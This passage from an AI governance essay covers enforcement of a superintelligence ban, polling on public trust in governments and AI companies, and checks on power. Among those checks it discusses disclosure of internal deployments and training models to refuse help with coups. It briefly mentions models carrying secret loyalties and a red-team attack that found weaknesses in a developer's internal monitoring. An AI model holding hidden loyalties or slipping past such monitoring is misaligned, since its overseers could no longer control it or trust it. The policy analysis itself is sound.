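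American nuclear inspectors work inside the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a step in that direction, but they are there because the companies agreed to it. Existing law may also already apply to companies' internal use of AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines more than 20 legal texts for wording that could be read that way. Nobody will know which readings are right until a regulator or a court adopts one.

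### The enforcer of a ban

A ban on building AI needs an enforcer who can find chips, enter data centres and punish people who disobey. Distrust of powerful actors is a natural reason to support a ban, but anyone who distrusts governments too much to let them oversee superintelligence has to explain why governments would use these enforcement powers well.

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it on chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. They say cutting-edge AI needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity that a ban need be no more invasive to the average person than controls on nuclear weapons technology. They also want treaties that forbid governments to build superintelligence, so that governments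 would not gain a power denied to companies.

The claim about the average person is convincing for now, since hardly anyone owns enough chips for the same institute's draft treaty to affect them. It is less convincing for researchers, because the treaty would restrict what they publish and teach. Chesterman points out that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials, while AI is a loose term for things with very wide uses. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, so the nuclear comparison fits the treaty's controls on hardware well but its controls on ideas badly.

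Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their answer depends on acting now. If chips and methods keep improving, they say, in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop. Enforcing a ban would then mean monitoring laptops. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict research early, which is the more intrusive part of the plan.

The history of nuclear treaties also gives reason to doubt that a ban would bind all governments equally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All five still have them, and they accept much weaker inspections than the other members do. The draft treaty on superintelligence would give the United States and China a similar privilege by letting each veto an inspection of its own sites. Smaller countries might have little say. Chesterman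 cites a United Nations report on prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven wealthy countries took part in all of them and more than a hundred countries took part in none.

Even so, the fear of unaccountable power counts more heavily against supervised building of superintelligence than against a ban. A government that enforces a ban gets inspectors, lists of chips and some new criminal laws. States have abused such powers before, and citizens have sometimes taken them back. If a government instead oversees the building of a superintelligence, it may get to use it, and citizens might then be unable to take back any power. This comparison fails if the enforcer cheats, because a state that secretly broke the ban would have the strongest AI and no competitors. The ban also wouldn't protect against the misuse of existing models, which the draft would leave in service.

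### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it will regulate AI well. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 67% had not too much confidence or none in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024.

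Much of this distrust depends on who is in office. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI in 2024, under President Biden. By 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Supporters of strict government control should therefore imagine the other party holding those powers, as many voters apparently do. The Los Angeles Times reported in October that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

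Americans generally trust companies little more, and sometimes much less. In the same Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published in September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*.

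In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 61% trusted technology companies to ensure guardrails on AI, far above the 15% Anthropic found. Independent experts came first with 71%, while federal agencies had 51% and elected officials 37%. Ensuring guardrails is a narrower job than deciding how AI develops, and respondents could evidently trust several groups at once, which may explain part of the gap with Anthropic's figure but hardly all of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, and respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies. Both organisations campaign on AI policy, but both surveys ranked experts above technology companies.

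People elsewhere also hesitate to trust the two countries that would run the draft treaty. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as a sample of Americans, in early 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A median of 55% trusted their own country, with national shares ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

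These polls measure reputation more than competence, and few people have had reason to think about coups. In Quinnipiac's poll, which came closest to the subject, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The 52% presumably includes people who were thinking of criminals and terrorists as well as presidents and chief executives.

### Checks on whoever is in control

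Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to divide authority over AI. They say governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's AI would not affect every system. Developers should enforce rules against misuse and search their models for secret loyalties. Such rules have to apply to the people at the top, unlike American nuclear launch rules, which prevent any missile officer from launching a weapon alone but let the president order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

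Disclosure would help outsiders notice a problem. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what companies should reveal about the models they use for their own research and operations. Their list includes:

- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are;
- which uses the company prohibits;
- how long the models work without a human steering them;
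- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

The public would get summaries, and regulators or auditors would get the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues concede that news of a company moving more computing power to internal use could push competitors to do the same. As an example of what outsiders can find, they cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Their list doesn't include whose orders a model is trained to follow, which would be an easy and useful addition.

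Some abuses will come to light only if an employee reports them. SB 53 protects certain employees who do, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act as it stood in January. The dismissals at OpenAI showed why researchers may want clear rules about whom they can talk to. Even strong protection will help less as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will be able to notice abuses. Auditors would then need records of what the models did and who told them to do it, stored where the company's leaders cannot alter them.

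Sharing strong models more widely would reduce the advantage of exclusive access. If legislatures, courts, auditors and several companies could all use them, a plotter would face opponents with similar abilities. The secret American framework also gives "trusted partners" early access, but partners whom the executive picks in private are not much of a check on the executive. Publishing the weights would spread access furthest, but criminals would get the model too. Giving many independent institutions supervised access would be less open but would avoid most of that danger.

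Developers could also try to give AI something like the soldier's power to refuse, by training models not to help with a coup whoever gives the order. A model could refuse to help and still let people correct it or switch it off, though refusal seems to conflict with keeping AI under control. Keep The Future Human argues that a superhuman system would either obey some human command absolutely or sometimes act against explicit orders, in which case people would not fully control it. A developer able to retrain the model could remove the refusal, so several people should have to approve any such change. The rule against helping with a coup would also have to cover the helpful-only versions that staff use, since a plotter inside the company would choose those.
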